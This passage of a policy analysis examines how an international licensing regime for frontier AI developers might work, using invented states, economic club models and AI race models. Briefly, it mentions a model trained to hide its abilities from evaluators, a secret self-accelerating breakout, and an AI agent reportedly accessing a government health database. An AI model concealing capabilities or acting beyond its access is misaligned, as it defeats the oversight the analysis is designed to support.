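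In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) argued that the United States now has licensing in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, makes the argument more fully, based partly on the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the other side of politics, calling the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise".

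Developers now have strong reason to wait for approval, and the government has acquired something like the power to suspend a licence, though it has not created one. The executive order of 2 June expressly declined to authorise any compulsory licensing, and the administration has not published the terms of its voluntary framework. A company therefore cannot know what it must do to qualify or how to appeal.

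The order worked because Anthropic's offices, staff and bank accounts were under American jurisdiction. Foreign governments had no say in it, although their citizens also lost access to the model. If the model had belonged to the Pentagon, the Commerce Department probably would not have sent the letter, and only the president, Congress or an American court could have stopped the project.

Other states have some leverage over the United States. A Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a Dutch company alone makes the machines that print their finest patterns. But Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence, and the Dutch machines contain American parts. In the game, either government would stand to lose a great deal by testing whether Washington would give way. If the United States could help revoke Cedar's licence but nobody could revoke the licence of an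 American state project, the treaty would look to Sorland like the unequal bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What happens to the model

A developer still has its model weights after its licence is revoked. The weights of a 500-billion-parameter model fit on a portable drive, and sixteen H100 chips, which cost roughly half a million dollars in total, have enough memory to run it. After revocation, the authority therefore has to prevent Cedar from using its existing weights as well as from training new models.

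It could try to take custody of the weights. Collecting Cedar's drives would need Sorland's consent, and Cedar could hand over one copy and keep another. A better method would be to encrypt the weights during training, so that they run only on protected computers, and divide the key among several states. Norland and Westmark could then withhold their parts of the key after a breach without asking Sorland. But Sorland would have had to agree to the system before training began, and no inspector could prove that Cedar had never made an unencrypted copy. The protected computers would also have to withstand attacks by a government that had them in its buildings.

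Cutting off Cedar's supply of chips needs the consent of the exporting states but not of Sorland, and it works slowly. If a tenth of Cedar's 100,000 chips failed each year, 59,000 would still be running after five years. Cedar would fall behind developers with newer chips, but it could go on using its forbidden model. Controls built into the chips could take effect much sooner. Gomes describes caps on the computing available to unverified jobs, and after a breach the authority could refuse to verify Cedar's jobs. But chips with these controls would have to be in Cedar's data centre before the breach, and Sorland would have good reason to look for chips without them.

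Shutting down the data centre is the fastest way to stop a training run, and it also prevents Cedar from running thousands of copies of the model at once. In Sorland, this requires the help of Sorland's police or electricity company, but if Cedar rented its chips in Westmark, Westmark's government could do it. A treaty could therefore require every licence holder to keep a large share of its computing in another member state. Norland would have to accept the same rule for Alder, and both governments would worry about spies in the host country.

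Without the host's consent, the remaining options are sabotage and military attack. An attack on Cedar's data centre could start a war, and it might destroy the chips while copies of the weights survived elsewhere. Sorland would probably then expel the inspectors who could have looked for those copies. After the strikes on Iran, the country refused the IAEA access to the bombed facilities, so the agency could not establish their condition or account for the nuclear material associated with them.

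Revoking a licence doesn't help once a developer has published its model's weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that the developer then loses control of the model, although export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order of 12 June would have come too late. Developers should therefore need separate approval to publish weights, which the authority would give only for models it never expected to recall.

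The authority has the best chance of stopping a dangerous model before training ends, because the developer still needs a large site and has no finished model to hide. The treaty could let the authority suspend a run on reasonable suspicion and compensate the developer if the suspicion was wrong. At $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for ten days would cost $48 million. Sorland would still have to enforce the suspension if Cedar refused to stop, but it would be giving up ten days of work rather than a finished model.

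## States and developers outside the regime

All the penalties on Cedar depended on Sorland having joined the treaty. A state that never joined has no duty to admit inspectors, and its developers have no licences to lose.

### Which states have to join

The United States and China matter most, because their companies train nearly all frontier models. Gomes cites estimates that the two countries together have about 90 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power. If either stayed out, the other would be holding back its own companies while its main rival's companies carried on.

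A second group of states, made up of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, controls the supply of chips. South Korea makes most of the specialised memory, and Japan supplies essential chemicals and tools. If these states joined, the regime could deny an outsider new hardware. Taiwan is a difficult case because China claims it and it has no seat at the UN. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem in 2002 by admitting Taiwan as a customs territory, and an AI treaty could do the same.

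Most states use AI but do not develop it. They matter less at first, but they can offer customers, land and electricity to a developer that cannot get a licence elsewhere. They also have reasons to want rules. For example, the Center on International Cooperation reports that on the day of the Security Council meeting in September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

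The treaty could take effect once the United States, China and the main chip-supplying states had ratified it, and other states could join later. The list of required states should be short. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs 44 named states to ratify it, and it is still not in force.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

On 22 September the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore among the signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The signatories called for mandatory testing before a model's release, with outside experts assessing the risks, as well as common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They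 also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance, and bring states together when AI passed agreed thresholds. That body would have several of the powers a licensing authority needs, but not the power to refuse permission.

The American government opposes any such body. President Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" at the UN that week (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against a drift toward global governance. Kratsios had already told a UN meeting a year earlier that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

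China took the opposite side at the Security Council. It does not object to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and in July 2025 its premier proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But China has a veto in the Security Council, so oversight that depended on the Council could not apply to Chinese companies without Beijing's consent. Supporting the UN also does not commit China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

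The two governments have made more progress with each other. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the same talks Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump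 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. A channel for reporting incidents would be useful to a licensing regime, but these agreements do not limit what a company may train.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 this month. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists the compact's four guardrails: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. Britain's AISI is to propose standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law,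 and accepts that governments may have to start on safeguards before the summit.

In November 2026, METR measured that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will be roughly nine times as long by the summit. When Burnham presented the plan to MPs, he read them a letter in which AISI warned that companies were already using AI to build their next models (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

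Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash (Enikos, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, 2026). But that crash had already hurt every G20 government. Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). This may be why he did not sign the 21-country statement. He is also building an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026), which may make him look less neutral to China. Krasodomski argues that the plan needs the support of both countries (*How the UK should push for safer AI*, 2026).

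### Few members or weak rules

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties survive when no world government can enforce them. He looked for treaties that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Suppose ten identical states can each restrain their AI developers. A state that does so loses 10, but its restraint is worth 4 to every state, including itself. A state acting alone would therefore lose 6 overall, and two acting together would lose 2 each. Three would gain 2 each (3 × 4 − 10), so they sign a treaty. None of them leaves, because the other two would then stop restraining their developers and all three would gain nothing. The seven states outside the treaty gain 12 each without restraining their own developers. Any of them would gain only 6 as a fourth member, so none joins. The ten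 states gain 90 in total, compared with 300 if all of them had joined.

If one state's restraint is worth only 1.1 to each of the ten states, including itself, members gain only if all ten take part (10 × 1.1 − 10 = 1). A single departure would end the treaty, so everyone stays, but the total gain is only 10. Negotiators can also attract more members by asking less of each one, which Barrett studied in later work. Treaties therefore tend to have either a few members with demanding obligations or many members with light ones.

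The Manchester Compact would include many states but require little of them. A licensing treaty between the United States and China would require much more, and it could cover most frontier development with only two members because they have so much of the world's computing power. The ten states in Barrett's model are identical, so no two of them could cover most of the activity being regulated. But outsiders in his model only benefit from other states' restraint, while an outsider in AI could also overtake the members, so it has even more reason to stay out.

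### Making it costly to stay out

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to attract more members without weakening the rules. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from states outside the club. In his model of 15 regions, tariffs of a few percent were enough to sustain a large club at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but were much less effective at $100.

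Suppose Sorland exports $400 billion a year to club members, and joining the club would cost it $30 billion a year in slower AI development. If Sorland's exporters absorb the whole tariff, a 5 percent tariff costs them $20 billion a year and Sorland stays out, while a 10 percent tariff costs them $40 billion and Sorland joins. If Norland, which buys half of those exports, leaves the club, the 10 percent tariff costs only $20 billion and Sorland stays out. If Sorland thinks an AI lead is worth $200 billion a year, even the full club would need a 50 percent tariff to persuade it to join. A club can therefore persuade governments that want AI mainly for commerce much more easily than those that think it will decide the next war.

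A club could also withhold AI goods and services themselves.

| What members withhold | Who has to act | How soon it hurts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | A few supplier states | Over years | Existing chips keep working |
| Cloud access | Every state with large data centres | Within days | Does little to states with their own |
| Their markets for AI services | Each state with customers | Within weeks | Members lose good models too |

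Chip controls suit an agreement with few members and demanding commitments, because a few suppliers are enough to restrict access. But the controls give an outside state a reason to join only if joining would end them. The United States tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen summit, BigGo Finance reports, and the leaders left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If China expects the controls to stay even if it joins, they give it no reason to accept licensing. A promise to relax them might give it one, but China would then have more chips if it later abandoned the rules.

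Cutting off unlicensed developers' cloud access requires far more member states. If nineteen of twenty states with large data centres turn these developers away, the twentieth gets all their business. Barrett's theory predicts that some state will take it, so the club would have to penalise states that host unlicensed developers as well as the developers themselves.

A state can close its own market to unlicensed developers without waiting for other states to act. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the campaigner Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute says he wants every country to license AI companies and shut out those that cannot meet basic safety requirements. This could bring in companies whose governments refuse to join. Suppose Alder, a developer based in Norland, earned $60 billion a year, $15 billion of it in member states.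 If a licence cost it $5 billion, Alder would want one even if Norland stayed outside the regime.

The licence would have to cover all of Alder's models, or the company could show inspectors only the ones it sold abroad. Norland might forbid Alder to admit foreign inspectors, or put tariffs on the members' goods. The members' hospitals and businesses would also lose Alder's models, so ministers would be under pressure to make exceptions. Together, the 21 countries could probably improve testing of the products they buy, but they could not control what American companies train for their own use.

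### American permits for seabed mining

The United States already issues its own licences outside an international regime. It never joined the Law of the Sea convention, and a 1980 law lets it license American companies to mine the international seabed. In 1984 it issued exploration licences to four consortia. Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and several others had similar laws and agreed with the United States not to license overlapping sites.

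In 1994, supporters of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea agreed to remove terms that rich countries disliked, including compulsory transfer of mining technology. Most of those countries then joined, but the US Senate never approved the treaty.

In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law. The Metals Company, whose subsidiaries hold the Nauru and Tonga contracts from the International Seabed Authority, applied within days through an American subsidiary. In January 2026 the US government let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together, and the company filed a new application for about 65,000 square kilometres. The Authority still renewed Nauru's contract that July.

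The convention forbids its members to recognise mining rights that a company acquires outside it. The Metals Company depends on two of those members, because its mining ship belongs to a contractor based in Switzerland and it plans to process the metal in Japan. The Swiss and Japanese governments could therefore do more to stop the company than the Authority can.

An AI authority would face the same problem if the United States licensed American developers on its own terms. A company that the authority had turned down could apply through an American affiliate, and members might hesitate to punish it for fear of losing the rest of its business. Members would also have less leverage than in the seabed case, because an AI company doesn't need ships or smelters to deliver its product. A regime without the United States would also leave out most frontier AI development. The seabed case suggests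 that outsiders may join if members change the terms, but that took twelve years, and nobody was mining commercially in the meantime.

### Models that anyone can download

Some outsiders do not need to train a frontier model, because a developer has published one. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the filtering undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

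Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and a month later the model led all open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* A licensing authority would have had twelve days to object between the launch and the publication of the weights. Revoking Moonshot's licence after that would not have removed any copies of the model, and anyone with a copy can try to train the missing skills back in.

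There is a good case for publishing model weights. Xinhua reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more use of open-source tools to spread control, even though AI agents had attacked his own company. For a state with no licensed developer, a published model may be the only strong AI that a foreign government cannot switch off. A ban on publishing would give such states another reason to stay out of the regime.

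How long a licensing regime can keep a dangerous ability out of general use depends on how far published models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the gap at about three months in October 2025. Finke's seven months for Chinese models behind American ones is a rough guide too, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. If licensing slows the leaders and the publishers carry on as before, the gap closes:

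months until published models catch up = gap in months / (1 − licensed pace as a share of the old pace)

If licensing halved the leaders' pace, published models that started 3 months behind would catch up in 6 months, and those that started 7 months behind would catch up in 14. Catching up might take longer, because the developers of published models learn from the leaders and would probably slow down with them. Even so, a limit set by a regime without China might be effective for only about a year.

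A regime that included both powers and required approval to publish weights could keep dangerous abilities from outsiders for longer. The remaining outsiders would have few chips and would have to wait for training to need less compute. At the speeds in the earlier examples, a group with 1,000 chips can do 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the compute required falls threefold a year, the group could reach it in about four years. If it falls tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's best guess, the group could reach it in two. The wait could be shorter if AI speeds up research into training methods, or longer if those methods work well only in very large runs.

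Governments would have to use those two to four years to prepare for the ability's spread, for example by repairing software that such models could be used to attack. Once the defences were ready, the authority could allow developers to publish older models, which would also give states without a developer a reason to join.

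## Whether several licensed developers would still race

Suppose Norland and Sorland have joined the treaty, and Alder, Birch and Cedar hold licences. The three companies still compete, and each gains by having the strongest AI model first. Economists and AI researchers have built simple mathematical models of such races, which help to show what a licence would change and what it would not.

### A model of the race

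*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

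A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. The enmity e is 0 if the team does not mind who wins, and 1 if it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so when μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en). If each knows only its own, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1). If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. None of these can exceed 1. With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

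| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

Extra hostility between teams makes the race more dangerous, and so do extra teams, with one exception. Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. When the importance of skill (μ) is 6 and hostility (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team rarely beats four others.

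In the table, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous, which is a problem for a regime built on inspection. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this depends on how much luck affects the outcome. In their model, two states compete, and the better performer is more likely to win but can still lose. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if the race's "decisiveness" is 1, 65 percent if it is 6 and 88 percent if it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are level cut safety to get ahead. The first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high (above about 6 in their main example), so open knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race safer than secrecy does.

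Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have, and the United States, believing itself behind, built 40 by 1961, when the Soviet Union had four. They picked their cases to fit the model, so the cases are weak evidence for it. Even so, an AI authority can easily take the precaution of keeping the quality of Alder's next model secret from Cedar, which needs to know only that Alder is obeying the rules.

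People playing a similar game also respond strongly to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 172 pairs chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so or when they were falling behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the setback hurt only the player who took the risk. If companies behave in the same way, assuring them that their rivals are developing safely may improve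 safety more than warning them about accidents.

### Adding a licence to the model

The model can represent a licence as a minimum safety level f that inspectors enforce perfectly. In one example, two developers, Alder and Cedar, are equally able, fully hostile (e = 1) and aware of each other's strength. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If Alder lowers its safety to 0.99, it always wins and expects a payoff of 0.99. Cedar can respond with 0.98, and without a licence they keep undercutting each other until both reach zero safety. With a minimum of 0.9, competition removes every precaution above that level, so both end at 0.9 and the chance of disaster is 10 percent.

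The outcome is better when one company is ahead. The minimum stops Cedar from catching up by dropping below 0.9, so Alder can raise its safety level to 0.9 plus its lead, up to 1, without falling behind. For the two hostile teams in the bottom row of the table, the minimum cuts the average risk from 42 percent to about 0.5 percent. But that average depends on random draws that seldom produce close rivals, and real frontier developers may be much more evenly matched. They also race again with each new generation of models. If the minimum leaves a 5 percent risk each time, the risk over five generations is 23 percent.

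A lone developer in the model has no rivals, so its payoff is s and it chooses complete safety. This result depends on several assumptions. Precautions harm a team only by setting it back in the race, so a lone developer loses no money by waiting. Complete safety is possible, and the developer knows how to achieve it. The developer also bears the full loss from a disaster.

A real monopolist might hurry to please investors or a president before an election. It might also be wrong about how safe its AI is, with no competitor to notice. The model also leaves out abuse of power, so a lone developer that built a perfectly obedient AI and used it to take over its country would count as a success in the model.

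### Whether the rules cover what matters

Licensing would end the race between Alder, Birch and Cedar if four conditions held. The rules would have to cover whatever makes AI dangerous. Inspectors would have to notice breaches in time. The penalties would have to outweigh the gain from cheating, and a small lead would have to be too little to win the whole contest.

A rule may cover too little, as when the naval powers limited battleships and then competed in building cruisers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies this problem for AI. In Gan's model, three companies divide their compute among research, safety and customers while AI advances from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. They start with 50 percent on research and 5 percent on safety. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that speed, a figure taken from a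 scenario by the AI Futures Project.

If a regulator makes each company spend 25 percent on safety, the companies stop spending on customers and raise research to 75 percent. The risk falls only to 54 percent. If the regulator also sets the same research share for all three companies, the risk falls to 4 percent. By this estimate, a licence that audits safety work but doesn't limit the speed of development would leave most of the risk in place. Gan makes this criticism of the White House accord of September 2026.

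With safety spending left at 5 percent, the common rule that suits the companies best nearly halts research, cutting it to 0.06 percent of compute, and stretches the period from 18 months to 69. It still leaves a 6 percent risk, because even companies acting together prefer earlier profits. If the rule may delay progress by at most a year, the risk falls only to 47 percent. These figures all depend on an assumed starting figure of 75 percent, which nobody has measured. Starting from 25 percent instead, the best common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent.

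Defenders of licensing can reply that a licence can limit the pace of development as well as require safety spending, and that a safety case can force a developer to address dangers that no rule lists. This is a fair answer for dangers that somebody has thought of, but for unforeseen ones a regulator can do little except slow every developer down and watch for problems.

### Whether inspectors would notice in time

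*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two rival firms would hold back without a regulator. In the model, safety knowledge advances steadily, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can keep pace with safety knowledge out of self-interest, and constant racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

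A licence could help most in that middle range, because it could settle what firms expect of one another. But when firms can hide a new model until they deploy it, they will keep holding back there only if the hidden period is short. The paper's formula also implies that inspectors must be quicker when companies are less afraid. With parameters from one of the paper's examples and a constant risk, cutting the danger by a third shortens the longest tolerable delay by about 86 percent.

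Alder could hide a better training method more easily than a large training run. A frontier run needs a big site for months, so meters and embedded evaluators should detect it in time. A method may be known only to a few engineers until they use it on compute the authority has already approved. Evaluators could still detect the result if they tested Alder's internal models every few weeks, unless Alder trained a model to hide its abilities.

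### Whether penalties would deter

In the race model, Alder's temptation is large. Cheating slightly raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.99 when Cedar is honest. If the authority catches Alder with probability p and takes away the use of the model, leaving it with nothing, Alder stays honest when:

(1 − p) × 0.99 < 0.5

The probability of detection, p, has to exceed only about 0.5, which inspectors can achieve. But if Alder pays a fine and keeps the model, it has still won the race, so even certain detection may not deter it from racing. Taking away the model depends on the sponsoring state, and this is the weakest part of revocation.

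Companies may welcome rules that bind everyone. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Such a firm would gladly accept a limit that also bound all its rivals, but it would still be tempted to break the limit once the others had slowed down.

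Governments are harder to deter than companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a state, but that controlling one beyond its borders is difficult. If Norland's government secretly wants Alder to win, Sorland has to penalise Norland itself, and may do so too late.

### Whether a small lead would be decisive

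Companies can race for a lead even if it would not be decisive. In Gan's model, a company a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the commercial prize only 55 percent of the time, and the companies still race hard. A licence can deal with that kind of race, because a company that loses this round can try again. A decisive lead is far more dangerous, since the winner could ignore the authority and the loser might never get another chance.

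Critics of the race metaphor argue in Lawfare that AI competition has no finish line. Rivals quickly copy, distil and reverse-engineer each other's work, so a developer that races ahead often speeds up its rivals too. AI products also have few of the network effects that keep customers with whoever came first. This argument fits the market for chatbots and coding tools well, but it would no longer hold if the leader's AI improved itself faster than rivals could copy it.

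Suppose Alder and Cedar advance at the same licensed pace until Alder secretly starts using its best model for AI research. Alder's research speed then doubles every three months, while Cedar's stays the same. The table shows Alder's lead when inspectors find out, in months of progress at the licensed pace.

| Inspectors notice after | Alder's lead |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 days |
| 3 months | 1.3 months |
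| 6 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 53 months |

The doubling time is invented, but the table would show the same pattern with a different one. If inspectors catch Alder within a month, the regime has lost almost nothing, but if they take a year, they face a developer more than four years ahead, which still has its model and may be able to defend itself against sanctions, sabotage or worse. Cedar's managers can work this out too, so if they doubt that inspectors would notice in time, they have a reason to break out first.

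The danger from racing may be greatest near the end of development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that verification slows a two-player race during development but adds instability at the final "breakout" stage. However, its model assumes that the contest is close to winner-takes-all, which is the point in dispute.

Several things could slow a breakout. Research needs experiments, which use compute that meters can record. Ideas may also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is a substantial speed-up but far below the sixteenfold one that Alder reaches after a year in the example. But nobody knows where the acceleration will stop. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid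 growth in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

The rules could also keep a lead small. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses its models, and giving others cheap access to models almost as good as its best. The rules could also require the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) of its best one. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency improves tenfold each year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, that would keep rivals about seven months behind. If the leader sped up, the gap in months would shrink. But each sale would give thieves another place to steal the weights from, and Norland would be most reluctant to let Alder sell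 them to Cedar.

Gan considers the extreme case of sharing, in which every company publishes each discovery at once. No company could then get ahead, and in the model all of them would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. Real companies would publish late and withhold some work, and developers outside the regime would read everything that was published.

The claim that a small lead is not decisive therefore looks sound for AI that mainly serves customers, but doubtful for AI that can do most of the work of building its successor. A licensing regime that works well today could fail once AI can do that, even if the rules stay the same.

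### What several developers are good for

Forethought compared one Western project with several and tentatively favored several, although a single developer can look safer when so much depends on quick detection. Merging the projects would reduce racing among Western companies, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. It might also lead China to merge its own projects and try harder to steal the West's models. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it would attract more serious attacks.

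The main objection to a single project was that it could concentrate power. If only one project had the strongest AI, few outsiders would have the skill to notice if somebody secretly trained it to serve one person. The project would also have no competitor forcing it to sell its best models, so it could keep them for itself and the government it works with. A charter could require checks and balances, but a project that had grown powerful enough could ignore them.

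The group thought merging was probably bad on balance, but was very uncertain. It put the chance of doom from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, lower than many in the field do, and accepted that higher odds might favour merging. It also listed ways it could be wrong, including that regulation might fail to control racing between Western companies. One remedy it proposed was to require several projects to get approval from a central body before training much more capable AI. Such approval would be very close to a licence.

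Competition can also improve safety directly. Companies look for faults in each other's products and publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals. Evaluators with access to several developers' models can compare how often each model fails the same test. These benefits depend on customers and regulators being able to tell a safe model from one that only looks safe.

Using different safety methods helps if the world can survive one failure and learn from it, but does harm if it can't. If each of three methods has an independent 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 percent, compared with 10 percent if every company uses the same method. But the chance that at least one fails rises from 10 to 27 percent. Variety may also weaken the race. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that firms are more likely to rush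 to deploy too early when their technologies are more alike.

The philosopher Will MacAskill tentatively calls a joint international project to develop AGI the most desirable feasible option. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), his note on work he does not plan to continue, compares such a project with regulated private companies. He thinks the project would be more likely to hold a monopoly, which could reduce racing and leave time to deal with AI that has the wrong goals, and that it might protect its models better. But it would also concentrate power and probably innovate less, and he worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and how unusual such an institution would be.

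MacAskill's design tries to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence. Founding members would each hold part of the key to the model weights and could switch off the data centres. But the United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could pass ordinary decisions alone, and China would not be a founder. If China declined to join later, the project would still face a Chinese rival, with no shared inspections to reassure either side. Licensing developers in both countries would handle this rivalry better, if the two governments can agree to it. The advantage of MacAskill's project is that one set of managers could stop everything for a few months, which he thinks could be hugely valuable.

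### Competing on price while capability waits

A licensing regime could try to limit the race for capability while preserving other kinds of competition. Suppose the authority sets a ceiling on capability and announces that it will consider raising the ceiling in six months. Three licensed developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are all allowed to build up to it. Alder gains little by getting there in the second month, because it can't go further until the ceiling is raised for all three. In the meantime, they compete on price, reliability and the products they build around their models.

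This could work under the following conditions.

- The ceiling applies to models used inside the company as well as those on sale, and both states enforce it on the same dates.
- Inspectors can detect a breach within weeks, before it produces a lead worth having.
- A developer that breaks the ceiling loses the use of the model.
- Licence holders that fall behind can get access to good older models, so that they have less reason to gamble.
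- The authority raises the ceiling only when the safety evidence supports it, even if all three companies are ready and complaining.

Cheaper AI would make the ceiling less effective even if every developer obeyed it. If Birch cut the cost of running its model tenfold to win customers, the same budget would pay for ten times as many copies, or for much longer reasoning on one problem. Birch's licence would therefore also need a limit on computing per task.

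The authority would also have to treat AI research differently from other uses of approved models. A hospital or a bank can run as many copies of a model as it can afford without giving Birch a stronger successor. But if Birch puts a million copies to work on its own next model, developers are again competing on capability rather than on use. Once approved models are good enough to do this research, the licence would have to limit how much of its own AI a developer may use to build the next model.
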